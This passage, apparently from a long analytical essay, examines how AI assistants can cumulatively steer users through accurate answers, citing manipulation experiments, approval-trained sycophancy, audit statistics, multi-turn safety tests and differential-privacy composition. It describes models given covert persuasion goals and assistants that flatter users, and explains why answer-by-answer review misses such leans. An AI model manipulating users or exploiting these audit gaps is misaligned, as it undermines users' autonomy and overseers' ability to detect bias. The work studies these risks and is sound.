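The experiment on chatbot summaries of history, mentioned earlier, tested whether the selection and framing of true facts affects real readers. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike by 65,000 Seattle workers and student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written either with no political instruction or with a deliberately liberal or conservative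 framing.

Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

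The ordinary GPT-4o summaries shifted opinions roughly half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The effect is small, and Shu and colleagues could not detect it when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The participants hadn't asked for the information, and the comparison can't show which text was more neutral, since Wikipedia's editors also have to select and frame facts.

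Even so, the result is evidence that accurate answers can push readers' opinions in a particular direction. It is weaker evidence of steering, because GPT-4o may have picked up a habit of describing strikes and protests sympathetically from training that didn't favour any change in readers' opinions. In that case, the summaries influenced readers without anything steering them.

### A direction that no single answer has

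Suppose an electrician in Hull asks an adviser ten questions a week about pay, schools, housing and pensions, for a total of 2,600 over five years. Each question has two equally accurate and useful answers, one that makes moving to Canada look slightly better and one that makes staying look slightly better. When asked about wages, for example, the adviser could start with what electricians earn in Canada or with what it costs to requalify there.

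An even-handed adviser would choose each kind of answer half the time, and over five years chance would typically give one side a lead of about 50 answers. If the adviser instead chose the Canadian answer 52% of the time, that side's expected lead would be 104.

No single answer would reveal this lean, because an even-handed adviser could have given the same one, just as a single six doesn't show that a die is loaded. The lean comes from the rule that selects the answers, so the answers together can favour something even if none of them does on its own.

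The adviser's answers can lean in one direction without the adviser favouring that outcome. They might lean towards Canada because people who emigrate write about it online, while people who stay in Hull rarely write about staying. That lean would accumulate as quickly as a deliberate one. To call it steering, one would need evidence about why the adviser leans that way.

### Three advisers and a client who emigrates

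Suppose the electrician does emigrate, after five years of true answers from one of three advisers:

- A librarian finds him books and official web pages on whatever he asks about. She has no stake in where he lives.
- A relocation guide earns a commission if he moves, and has not told him so.
- An AI assistant has learned from user ratings, and users tend to give higher ratings to answers that encourage their plans. In the first month, he mentioned that he had always liked the idea of Canada.

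Four tests help to distinguish these cases. The table gives the likely results.

| Test | Librarian | Guide | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a favoured outcome? | No | Yes, his emigration | Yes, his approval |
| Does the influence persist when circumstances change? | No | Yes, towards emigration | Yes, towards whatever pleases him |
| Is the influence concealed? | Mostly not | Yes | Usually, in effect |
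| Would he endorse it on reflection? | Probably | Probably not | Hard to tell |

The persistence test comes from work on how to recognise an agent. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. If a system keeps changing its methods in ways that preserve its influence over someone, that influence is unlikely to be accidental.

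Suppose Canada tightens its visa rules. The librarian finds the new rules, and the electrician may give up the idea of moving there. The guide starts to mention a province with easier rules, or Australia if that also pays a commission. The guide would lose enthusiasm for the move if the commission ended.

The assistant would behave differently from both. If the electrician started saying he would miss his mother, it would start giving him good reasons to stay in Hull. It has a persistent tendency to please him but no tendency to favour Canada. On the definition used here, it steers him towards approving of its answers. The emigration is a side effect, and he set its direction himself, perhaps with one casual remark. This would change if training had also rewarded the assistant for something that emigration brings about, such as a new subscriber needing daily help in an unfamiliar country.

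Researchers testing an assistant can't change facts such as a country's visa rules, but they can change what the user says about himself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse a model in which an AI system gives politically tilted advice. They show that researchers can work out how far the advice responds to the facts, without changing those facts, by separately varying a person's stated preferences and existing beliefs. In their model, better-informed people also receive less tilted advice, so testing only well-informed users could make an assistant look better than it is.

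### Whether steering has to be concealed

Many philosophers consider concealment the defining feature of manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss. On this view, the guide's secret commission matters even if Canada suits the electrician well, because he would have weighed the guide's answers differently if he had known about it.

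Answers can be honest while the aim behind them is hidden. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In another, they told it to use manipulative techniques. Across the study, the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, and how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

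Concealment is nevertheless an unreliable test by itself. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that some manipulation is fully open. In one of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father gets his daughter to cancel a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. In another, a marketing expert in her late twenties starts to see adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes continual nagging, which is hard to miss, among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation.

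Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. Whether the guide had manipulated the electrician would then depend partly on how alert the electrician was. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so.

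This account fits training on approval quite well, because such training rewards an answer for being liked by the user, whether or not it helped them see good reasons. But Klenk's definition requires an aim, and it is disputed whether AI systems have aims. One could instead apply his test to the developer and ask whether the company checked that its training method rewards answers that inform people as well as answers that please them.

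Concealment is also hard to define for AI systems. Carroll and colleagues define it as how unaware a person is of the ways a system is trying to change them. Many systems may already meet this definition, because even their designers don't fully understand them. Even if the electrician has read that assistants flatter people, he may be unable to tell which of the 2,600 answers he received were affected. The writing-assistant experiments described earlier suggest that general warnings may not help much.

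### Endorsement by a changed judge

The remaining test is whether the electrician would endorse the influence on reflection, once he knew how the adviser had selected its answers. It is appealing because it respects his values and lets him approve of a fitness coach or language teacher who set out to change him.

The person judging the influence may have been shaped by it. Philosophers call preferences that people adjust to their circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who has sold his house and moved 5,000 kilometres from Hull has a similar reason to decide that Hull was never a good place to live.

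The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. The electrician is not a neutral judge of his move to Canada at either age, because at thirty he doesn't know what it is like to live there, and by forty he has Canadian friends and children who play ice hockey.

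Suppose nine in ten people like him are glad of their choice, whether they emigrate or stay. His satisfaction would then be almost no evidence that the adviser had served him well, because he would probably have been just as satisfied with the opposite choice.

Going back to his original views isn't a good solution either. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change even when nobody manipulates them, often for the better. Treating every change as harm would count learning as harm. They describe attempts to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but an estimate for one person over five years would be very uncertain.

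Asking the electrician about the adviser's method, rather than about his move to Canada, avoids part of the problem. Before his first question, he could say whether he would accept an adviser that earns a commission, or one that learns from what users like. His answer would not depend on how the move turned out. He could answer again each year, and a sudden loss of interest in how the adviser works might be a warning sign. This approach is still imperfect because he may not understand at the start what he is agreeing to.

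### Education as a counterexample

One reply is that all education shapes the person who later judges it. A school decides which true things to teach, and its pupils grow up to value what it taught them. On this argument, if such shaping makes the pupils' endorsement worthless, every good teacher is guilty of steering.

In one sense, many teachers steer, and few people object. A maths teacher wants pupils to learn algebra and influences them towards it. Klenk similarly accepts that, on his account, parents who influence young children without showing them reasons count as manipulating them, but he suspects that this is often permissible. Steering is not always wrong, even when it shapes someone's judgement.

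The reply works less well as a defence of every adviser. A child has many teachers, who disagree with one another, and parents can read the syllabus and complain about it. Good teaching also makes pupils better able to argue with their teachers. The electrician has had one adviser for five years, with no published syllabus, and may have become worse at finding things out for himself. These are differences of degree. Some schools do badly on all of them, and teaching in a state that allows only one history textbook is more like the assistant's advice than teaching in an average classroom is.

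An assistant could act more like a good teacher by explaining how it chose three classes out of twelve, or by giving the strongest case against a plan the user has already mentioned. It would still influence people, but the influence would be easier to judge.

### Comparing AI influence with citizens' deliberations

If neither the user's original views nor his later ones are a reliable standard, a third option is to compare an assistant's influence with that of a process most people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions on some policies, read balanced briefing material, discuss the policies in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then state their opinions again. People can accept this as a fair way to change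 minds even if they disagree about which opinions are right.

Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then had 4,088 other Americans talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls, such as tax reform, voting rules or how chatbots should behave. The rest talked about travel. Before and after the conversations, all participants gave their opinions on proposals from the polls (65 in all) on a scale from 0 to 10.

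About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, on political proposals (p = 0.02) and on proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). This association did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the discussion seems to have caused it. The six models had similar effects.

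One clear difference from the polls was that talking to an AI model left the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the political proposals practically unchanged (an increase of 0.03 points), whereas deliberation narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain this, because a chatbot may agree with each side where a fellow citizen would argue.

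The benchmark's baseline comes from outside the AI industry, so it might reveal a lean that all six models share. A negative association would be a serious warning.

A positive association is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because it measures only the pattern across proposals. It would be just as strong if the models moved people three times as far as deliberation did, or if they added the same extra push in favour of every proposal. It could also remain positive despite a strong push on one proposal that benefited the model's developer, though Hewitt and colleagues say researchers should investigate such divergences individually. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model might move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for example by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They recommend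 using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of fairness to different viewpoints, and advise against training models to score well on it.

The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, so the study can't show whether the resemblance to deliberation would last over years of use. The method also needs a recent deliberative poll on the same subject. Researchers have held more than 150 such polls on public policy, but a randomly chosen group of citizens can't easily deliberate about whether one electrician should leave Hull, or where a factory should buy its cartons. For choices like these, the nearest equivalent might be comparing the assistant's influence with that of several independent advisers who disagree and have nothing to gain from the result.

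## Why checking answers one at a time does not settle the total

Comparing an assistant with several independent advisers would be slow and expensive. Inspecting its answers is much cheaper, and developers can do it before they release a system. Answer-by-answer review means judging a system safe by inspecting its answers singly, without the history in which they occurred. It relies on two steps:

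1. Every answer in a sample is acceptable, so practically all of the system's answers are acceptable.
2. Practically all of its answers are acceptable, so people can safely use it for years.

The first step depends on the size of the sample. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all answers are unacceptable. That still allows for up to 30 unacceptable answers among the 10,000 received by the woman who asks ten questions a day, but reviewers can lower this limit by checking more answers. The second step can fail even if they check every answer and all of them are acceptable.

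### Pain that nobody notices being added

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. If acts with imperceptible effects could never be wrong, no turn would be wrong and the torturers would have done nothing wrong all day, a conclusion Parfit calls absurd.

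In his better-known second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but none of these "Harmless Torturers" makes any victim noticeably worse off. The first version is closer to an assistant with one user, because all the small effects on a person come from the same source.

Some people reply that pain can't get worse without the victim noticing, so a single turn does no harm. Parfit disagrees, but he argues that the torturers act wrongly either way, because they can still be blameworthy for what they do together. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, rejects the idea that acting together is what matters. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who press similar buttons but have no victims in common, so a million people each feel one barely perceptible shock. Each Inflictor causes as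 much pain in total as each Harmless Torturer, but McMahan thinks the Harmless Torturer's act is much worse because he knowingly adds to someone's agony.

Someone who inspected only the button presses could not tell these two cases apart, because they differ in what else is happening to the victim. Reviewing answers one at a time leaves out that kind of information.

The comparison with assistants is limited because the shocks all hurt, whereas many of an assistant's effects are helpful or cancel out. The torturers also know what they are adding to, and a developer may not. The example shows that a series of harmless-looking steps can do great harm, but not that any particular series does.

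### Offers that all look worth accepting

Unlike the torturers' victims, an assistant's user chooses every question. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a "self-torturer" who also chooses every step. In the version that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. She receives $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, and she can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so each offer looks worth accepting. If she accepts them all, she ends up rich but in unbearable pain, and would gladly return the money to go back to the start.

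According to White (2017), the most common reply is that she should make a reasonable plan at the start about when to stop, and keep to it. The purchasing desk could likewise decide never to give one supplier more than 40% of its orders. Such a limit would work even though no single order makes the firm dependent. Versions of this reply differ on what makes a plan reasonable and on why she shouldn't revise it along the way. White considers the approach incomplete.

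Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. Someone who never finishes writing a book has failed, but not because of any one afternoon spent reading the newspaper. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that their argument can't succeed if such projects are only instances of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The self-torturer is a person who is paid to turn up a pain device one setting at a time, where each increase is too small to notice. The dispute is about where that person's mistake lies, and the top setting is just as painful whichever side is right.

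Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy offer another reply, that neighbouring settings are in fact distinguishable. Suppose she tried every setting many times and described how each one felt. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The frequencies would then show a difference too small to notice in one comparison.

Tenenbaum and Raffman respond with the example of smoking. If each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer, there is no hidden difference between one and the next. Answers could work this way too. If each one had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading the woman to a decision she could not undo, a reviewer might reasonably accept any of them. Over 10,000 answers, the chance of at least one such decision would be 63%.

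In a version of the puzzle on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2011), the self-torturer can try all the settings once a week before returning to his own, so he can feel how far he has moved from the start. The woman can't spend an afternoon thinking as she did two years ago, so she has no equally direct way to check.

### A railway that nobody voted to close

The economist Alfred Kahn named a similar problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was a passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), it was the only reliable way to reach the city in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. In May 1959 the railway closed the line for lack of revenue. This dismayed commuters, who had chosen many times how to make a single journey but had never decided whether the line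 should exist.

One reply is that people may not have valued the railway enough to justify its cost. Kahn proposed testing this by asking how much each person would have pledged in prepaid tickets every year to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what people had actually spent on tickets, closing the line was to that extent a market failure. Kahn believed it was, but his evidence was introspection.

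Another economist, Burton Weisbrod, described a closely related problem, "option demand", in which people value being able to buy something they seldom use. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, replies that the option would have no value of its own if sellers could charge each customer as much as that customer was willing to pay. But he accepts that a market failure remains, because sellers can't do this and some people would leave others to pay.

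The purchasing desk could solve its version of the problem more easily, since it is only one buyer. To keep its old box supplier in business, it can guarantee a minimum number of orders. But someone at the firm has to consider whether the supplier will survive, and a clerk checking whether each of 2,000 recommendations is sensible might never do so.

### How many answers it takes to detect a lean

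Suppose a system often chooses between two equally good options and names the first 52% of the time instead of 50%. None of its answers is wrong. An auditor can find the lean by counting how often the system names each option, but needs about 3,900 answers to do so.

That number depends on how often the auditor is willing to be mistaken. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of accusing an even-handed system (the significance level) and to require an 80% chance of catching one with the lean (the power). The calculation for 3,900 answers is:

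1. An even-handed system would name the first option 1,950 times on average. By chance, the count would vary with a standard deviation of about 31, which is half the square root of 3,900.
2. The auditor raises the alarm if the count is above 2,001, or 1.645 standard deviations over the average. An even-handed system would exceed this 5% of the time.
3. A system with the lean would name the first option 2,028 times on average. This is far enough above 2,001 that it would set off the alarm about 80% of the time.

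The number of answers needed is roughly (1.243/d)², where d is the size of the lean (0.02 here), so halving the lean quadruples the number.

| How often the system names the first option | Answers needed | Time for the purchasing desk to receive them |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 7.4 years |
| 52% | 3,900 | 1.9 years |
| 55% | 620 | 15 weeks |
| 60% | 150 | 4 weeks |

If the two options are suppliers and the desk follows every recommendation, a 52% lean would have given the first supplier about 78 extra orders by the time the auditor had enough data. The electrician in Hull got 2,600 answers in five years from an adviser with the same lean towards Canada, and would have only a 65% chance of detecting that lean.

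These figures are optimistic because they assume that every answer involves the same choice, whereas the woman asks about subjects as different as recipes and rashes. They also assume a one-sided test, in which the auditor already knows which option the system might favour. An auditor who had to test for a lean towards either option would need about 4,900 answers. One who tested for a hundred different leans, and wanted no more than a 5% chance of any false alarm, would need about 10,700.

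Reviewers who only mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable would pass all 3,900 and miss the lean, because they would not record which option each answer named.

### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that AI safety work makes this mistake more widely. They define trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on histories of use, because attention goes to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They warn that finding no unacceptable response in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. Sampling whole conversations doesn't solve the problem if reviewers grade only the final answer.

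Li and colleagues give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the assistant might learn which explanations the person accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. They present this as a possibility to investigate, not something they have observed.

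They give three reasons why accumulated harm is hard to see. First, it is less noticeable. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such evidence. Second, its cause is hard to identify, because isolation can lead people to use an assistant as well as result from using one. Third, it is hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and an average can hide a group of people who were harmed. Searching many groups for such harm can also produce false findings.

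Li and colleagues propose testing how a system behaves over whole histories of use, while varying the order in which users disclose information, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Simulated users can help, but claims about distress or dependence need evidence from real people. Li and colleagues also want providers to state which configurations they tested and for how long. The amount of evidence should depend on the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need less than a permanent personal adviser. Monitoring also has a drawback, because detecting a harmful pattern may require keeping a sensitive record of someone's life.

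The position paper cautions that long use is not itself evidence of harm, because repetition also helps people learn and advice is supposed to change what people do. Anyone who claims harm therefore has to name a bad outcome and show how it relates to use of the system. This is a sensible standard, but the paper has no new measurements and doesn't try to meet it. Its argument is a good reason to study long histories but provides little evidence about how much harm such studies would find. The trials described earlier found mostly small effects over periods of weeks.

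Li and colleagues build on *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks to humanity. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The smaller disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes include cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination. Many of these are recognisable harms on their own, so checks on single outputs could prevent some of them. Li and colleagues, by contrast, consider cases in which every output may be acceptable. Kasirzadeh writes about whole societies, but the idea of a trigger also applies to a single firm. The manufacturer may depend on one packaging supplier for two years without problems, until a strike stops its production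 line.

### Pooled answers and paired prompts

Defenders of single-answer checks can point out that a system that only answers questions influences people only through what it says and leaves out, so any bias must appear somewhere in its answers. Auditors can pool answers from many users instead of waiting for one user to collect enough of them. A developer with thousands of business customers could gather 3,900 comparable recommendations in a day.

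This kind of pooling has already revealed patterns that single cases could not, such as the doubling of UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, searching the pooled conversations would probably have exposed the hidden instruction sooner than the weekly surveys, which never detected a change in opinion.

A count above 50% does not always mean that a system is biased, because the first supplier may be the better choice for more firms. To account for this, auditors can ask the same question twice and change one detail that should not matter, for example by swapping two suppliers' names but keeping the prices and delivery times where they are. If the system still favours the same name over thousands of these paired prompts, the name must be affecting its choice. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination in much the same way, by sending matched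 job applications under different names.

Sometimes a developer can measure a lean without collecting thousands of answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so if the answer is a single word, the developer can read off the 52%. This doesn't work as well for models that reason at length before they answer, because the answer depends on reasoning that can vary each time.

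These methods are good at catching a lean that points the same way for most users, such as a secret commission or a widespread bias from training would usually produce. They are much worse at catching effects that depend on one user's history. Suppose an assistant names Canada 52% of the time to people who once said they liked the idea of living there, and 48% of the time to people who said they would miss home. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled figure is exactly 50%.

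An auditor who suspected that this remark mattered could test it with about 1,900 answers for each version, or roughly the same total as before. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking models about the same personal conflicts with and without a student's memory profile. But after two years, an assistant may have stored hundreds of facts about a user. Even twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, which is too many for auditors to test.

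Some histories of answers can't be reduced to a lean towards one option. In the urn example, the assistant applies the same rule to every firm and favours neither supplier, yet many firms come to depend on one of them. Paired prompts also keep the question fixed, so they don't measure how an answer affects what the user asks next.

Auditors can measure a lean in the answers precisely and still not know how much it influenced users. The same 2-point lean could redirect a firm's spending but have no lasting effect on a person's opinions. Measuring that influence would take experiments that withhold or replay answers.

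### Tests of longer conversations

Developers do test some conversations as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message shows that the user may intend harm, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and found significant gains on every test set. OpenAI therefore already treats a user's history as relevant, at least for these dangers.

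The same report scores attempts to trick the model over many turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of an attacker's attempts, which is a much stricter test than an average. A model that resisted 99.9% of independent attempts would have only a 37% chance of resisting a thousand in a row. The method accounts for accumulation, but it works because each failure is recognisable by itself. A slight preference for suggesting bookkeeping would not count as a failure on any attempt.

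Longer tests improve on single questions. In an assessment of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health problems, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots that performed well on single turns still failed over several turns. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on mental health benchmarks that use simulated users who behave adversarially. A simulated user can respond to what the model says but, as Li and colleagues point out, can't become dependent.

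In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance that uses another language model to check whether an answer contains anything company policy disallows. The self-harm and violence tests in the Astra report likewise measure whether the model responds safely. These results are useful evidence about the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether people rely on it more after a year, which would require following people over that time.

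The woman's 10,000 answers also come from many short conversations rather than one long one, and hardly any of those conversations would contain a warning sign that a system such as safety context could combine with others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes another safeguard, gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, but someone who asks ten quick questions a day might never see one.

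## Differential privacy as a model for an influence budget

Checking answers one at a time would be enough if someone could prove that steps with small enough effects always have a small total effect. A result of this kind, which bounds the total effect of many steps from a bound on each step, is called a composition theorem. The best-developed ones come from differential privacy, a field of computer science with a similar problem. An organisation that publishes many statistics about a group can expose one person's secret, even if each statistic is harmless on its own.

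*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that provides health insurance and regularly sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

### Neighbouring databases

The usual protection is to add random noise to each number before publishing it. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. It compares two neighbouring databases, which are identical except for one person's record. A method of publishing is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases and every possible result,

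chance of the result with her record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

and the same is true with the two databases swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the organisation chooses. If ε is 0.01, then e^ε is about 1.01, so a result with a 20% chance without her record has at most a 20.2% chance with it. If ε is 1, the chance could be as high as 54%.

Many useful methods break this limit on rare occasions. A second number, δ (delta), allows for that by adding a small amount to the right-hand side:

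chance with her record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

Steinke suggests an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one in a million.

A survey technique called randomised response is a simple example of differential privacy. A researcher asks people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Each person privately tosses coins to decide whether to give the true answer (75% of the time) or the false one (25%). A "yes" is then three times as likely from a thief as from anyone else, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the number of thieves in a large group, but can't be confident about any one person.

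Dwork's *The Promise of Differential Privacy* describes the guarantee as a promise that "you will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting a study use your data. The promise covers only the difference that one person's record makes. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more whether or not she took part. The blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015) imagines a charity publishing basic statistics that reveal a man's secret, although he donated to a different charity and was never in the database.

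The guarantee also holds whatever people do with the results afterwards. They can combine the published numbers, feed them into other software or act on them, and ε and δ stay the same as long as they don't go back to the database. Researchers call this property post-processing.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have successfully deployed differential privacy, according to the American standards agency NIST.

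### Adding up the cost of many answers

Under basic composition, the simplest composition theorem, privacy losses add up. If each of two results is at most 1.01 times as likely with her record as without it, the pair is at most 1.01 × 1.01 times as likely. Multiplying the ratios means adding the εs, so k answers with the same ε have a total privacy loss of at most kε. This is true even if each question depends on earlier answers.

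Steinke shows that no smaller total is possible if the limit has to hold for every possible result. But the worst results are extremely rare. In his example, the total reaches kε only if all k noise terms are positive, which has probability 1 in 2ᵏ. With 20 answers, that is less than one in a million.

Suppose a system gives 10,000 randomised responses, each with an ε of 0.01. Each response is evidence about whether her record is in the database, and the privacy loss measures the strength of that evidence. The loss is +0.01 if the response points the right way, which happens 50.25% of the time, and −0.01 if it points the wrong way. The loss therefore averages 0.00005 per response, or 0.5 over all 10,000. The errors partly cancel, like the noise in the earlier model of drift, so the spread around that average grows only with the square root of the number of responses and reaches about 1. This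 makes a total near the worst case of 100 practically impossible.

Advanced composition makes use of this cancellation. In exchange for a small extra chance of failure, δ′, it lowers the limit on the total to

ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term allows for the spread and the second for the average. If each answer also has its own δ, these add up to kδ, so the overall chance of failure is kδ + δ′. For 10,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 and a δ′ of one in a million, the calculation is:

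1. ln(1/δ′) is about 13.8, so 2k·ln(1/δ′) is about 276,000, and its square root is about 526.
2. Multiplying 526 by 0.01 gives 5.26 for the first term.
3. The second term is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01005, or about 1.0, so the total is about 6.3.

| ε for each answer | Total for 10,000 answers, basic composition | Total for 10,000 answers, advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.54 |

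*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that the total grows like √k for fewer than 1/ε² answers, which is 10,000 if ε is 0.01. Beyond that, the second term, which grows in proportion to k, makes up more and more of the total.

### Filters and odometers

In advanced composition, a questioner can choose each question based on earlier answers, but must fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. Real users fix neither. Someone who gets a worrying answer about a rash may ask twenty more unplanned questions.

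*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A filter has a fixed budget and determines before each answer whether to continue or halt, so that the whole interaction stays within the budget. An odometer has no fixed budget but gives a running upper limit on the privacy loss so far, and with high probability that limit is correct at every moment. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that only a filter gives a guarantee in advance.

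Both already exist as software. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that tracks privacy loss as a Python program runs. If an analyst makes two noisy counts of the same data, each with an ε of 1, the odometer displays a total of 2.

Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the privacy losses as they occur works for both tools. Using the advanced formula on those losses does not give a valid odometer, because a questioner can choose when to stop.

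A gambler can exploit the same loophole. Suppose she bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin. After exactly 1,000 tosses, she has only about a 2% chance of being more than £63 (two standard deviations) ahead. But if she can stop whenever she likes, she can keep playing until she is two standard deviations ahead for the number of tosses so far, which is certain to happen eventually. The advanced formula likewise limits the privacy loss at a time fixed in advance, so a questioner who stops as soon as the answers have been unusually revealing can exceed the limit more often than the formula allows.

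Rogers and colleagues built a valid filter and a valid odometer, but with larger totals. By their filter's formula, 10,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 need a budget of about 8.6. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed most of this extra cost. Their filter keeps track of the sum of the squared costs, Σε², and halts before

√(2·ln(1/δ)·Σε²) + ½Σε²

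would exceed the budget. The same 10,000 answers then need only 5.8, slightly less than the advanced formula gives. An odometer has to be right at every moment and not just at the limit, so it still costs a little more. One of the odometers that Whitehouse and colleagues propose would show about 6.2 after these answers if its designer had tuned it for that point.

More exact accounting makes the budget harder to enforce. A single ε can't distinguish an answer that always reveals a little from one that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals a lot, so researchers can instead record the full range of possible losses. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) independently prove that a filter can fail if it just combines these records and halts when the result exceeds the budget.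 The budget may cover a first answer followed by either of two kinds of second answer, but not a questioner who sees the first answer and then picks whichever kind reveals more. Regehr and colleagues also found that, for a common class of methods, the guarantee weakens at worst by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers. Budgets that simply add the εs remain valid.

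### A budget for changes in belief

These theorems are about databases. One can apply them to influence in at least two ways, but doing so is extrapolation, not an established result about AI assistants.

The first way is to limit how far an assistant's answers move the user's beliefs. Each answer would use an amount of the budget equal to the change in the logarithm of the user's odds. Suppose the woman who asks ten questions a day thinks it equally likely that her new medicine did or did not cause her rash. A good answer makes her 90% sure that it did. Her odds rise from 1 to 9, so the answer uses ln 9, or about 2.2, of the budget.

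That one answer uses more than twice a total budget of 1, which would let the assistant move her only from 50% to 73%. If the assistant had to limit every answer to 0.001, it could move her only from 50% to 50.025%. Such a budget would keep the assistant from being useful, because people ask questions to change their beliefs. It would also count a true answer the same as a false one that moved her equally far.

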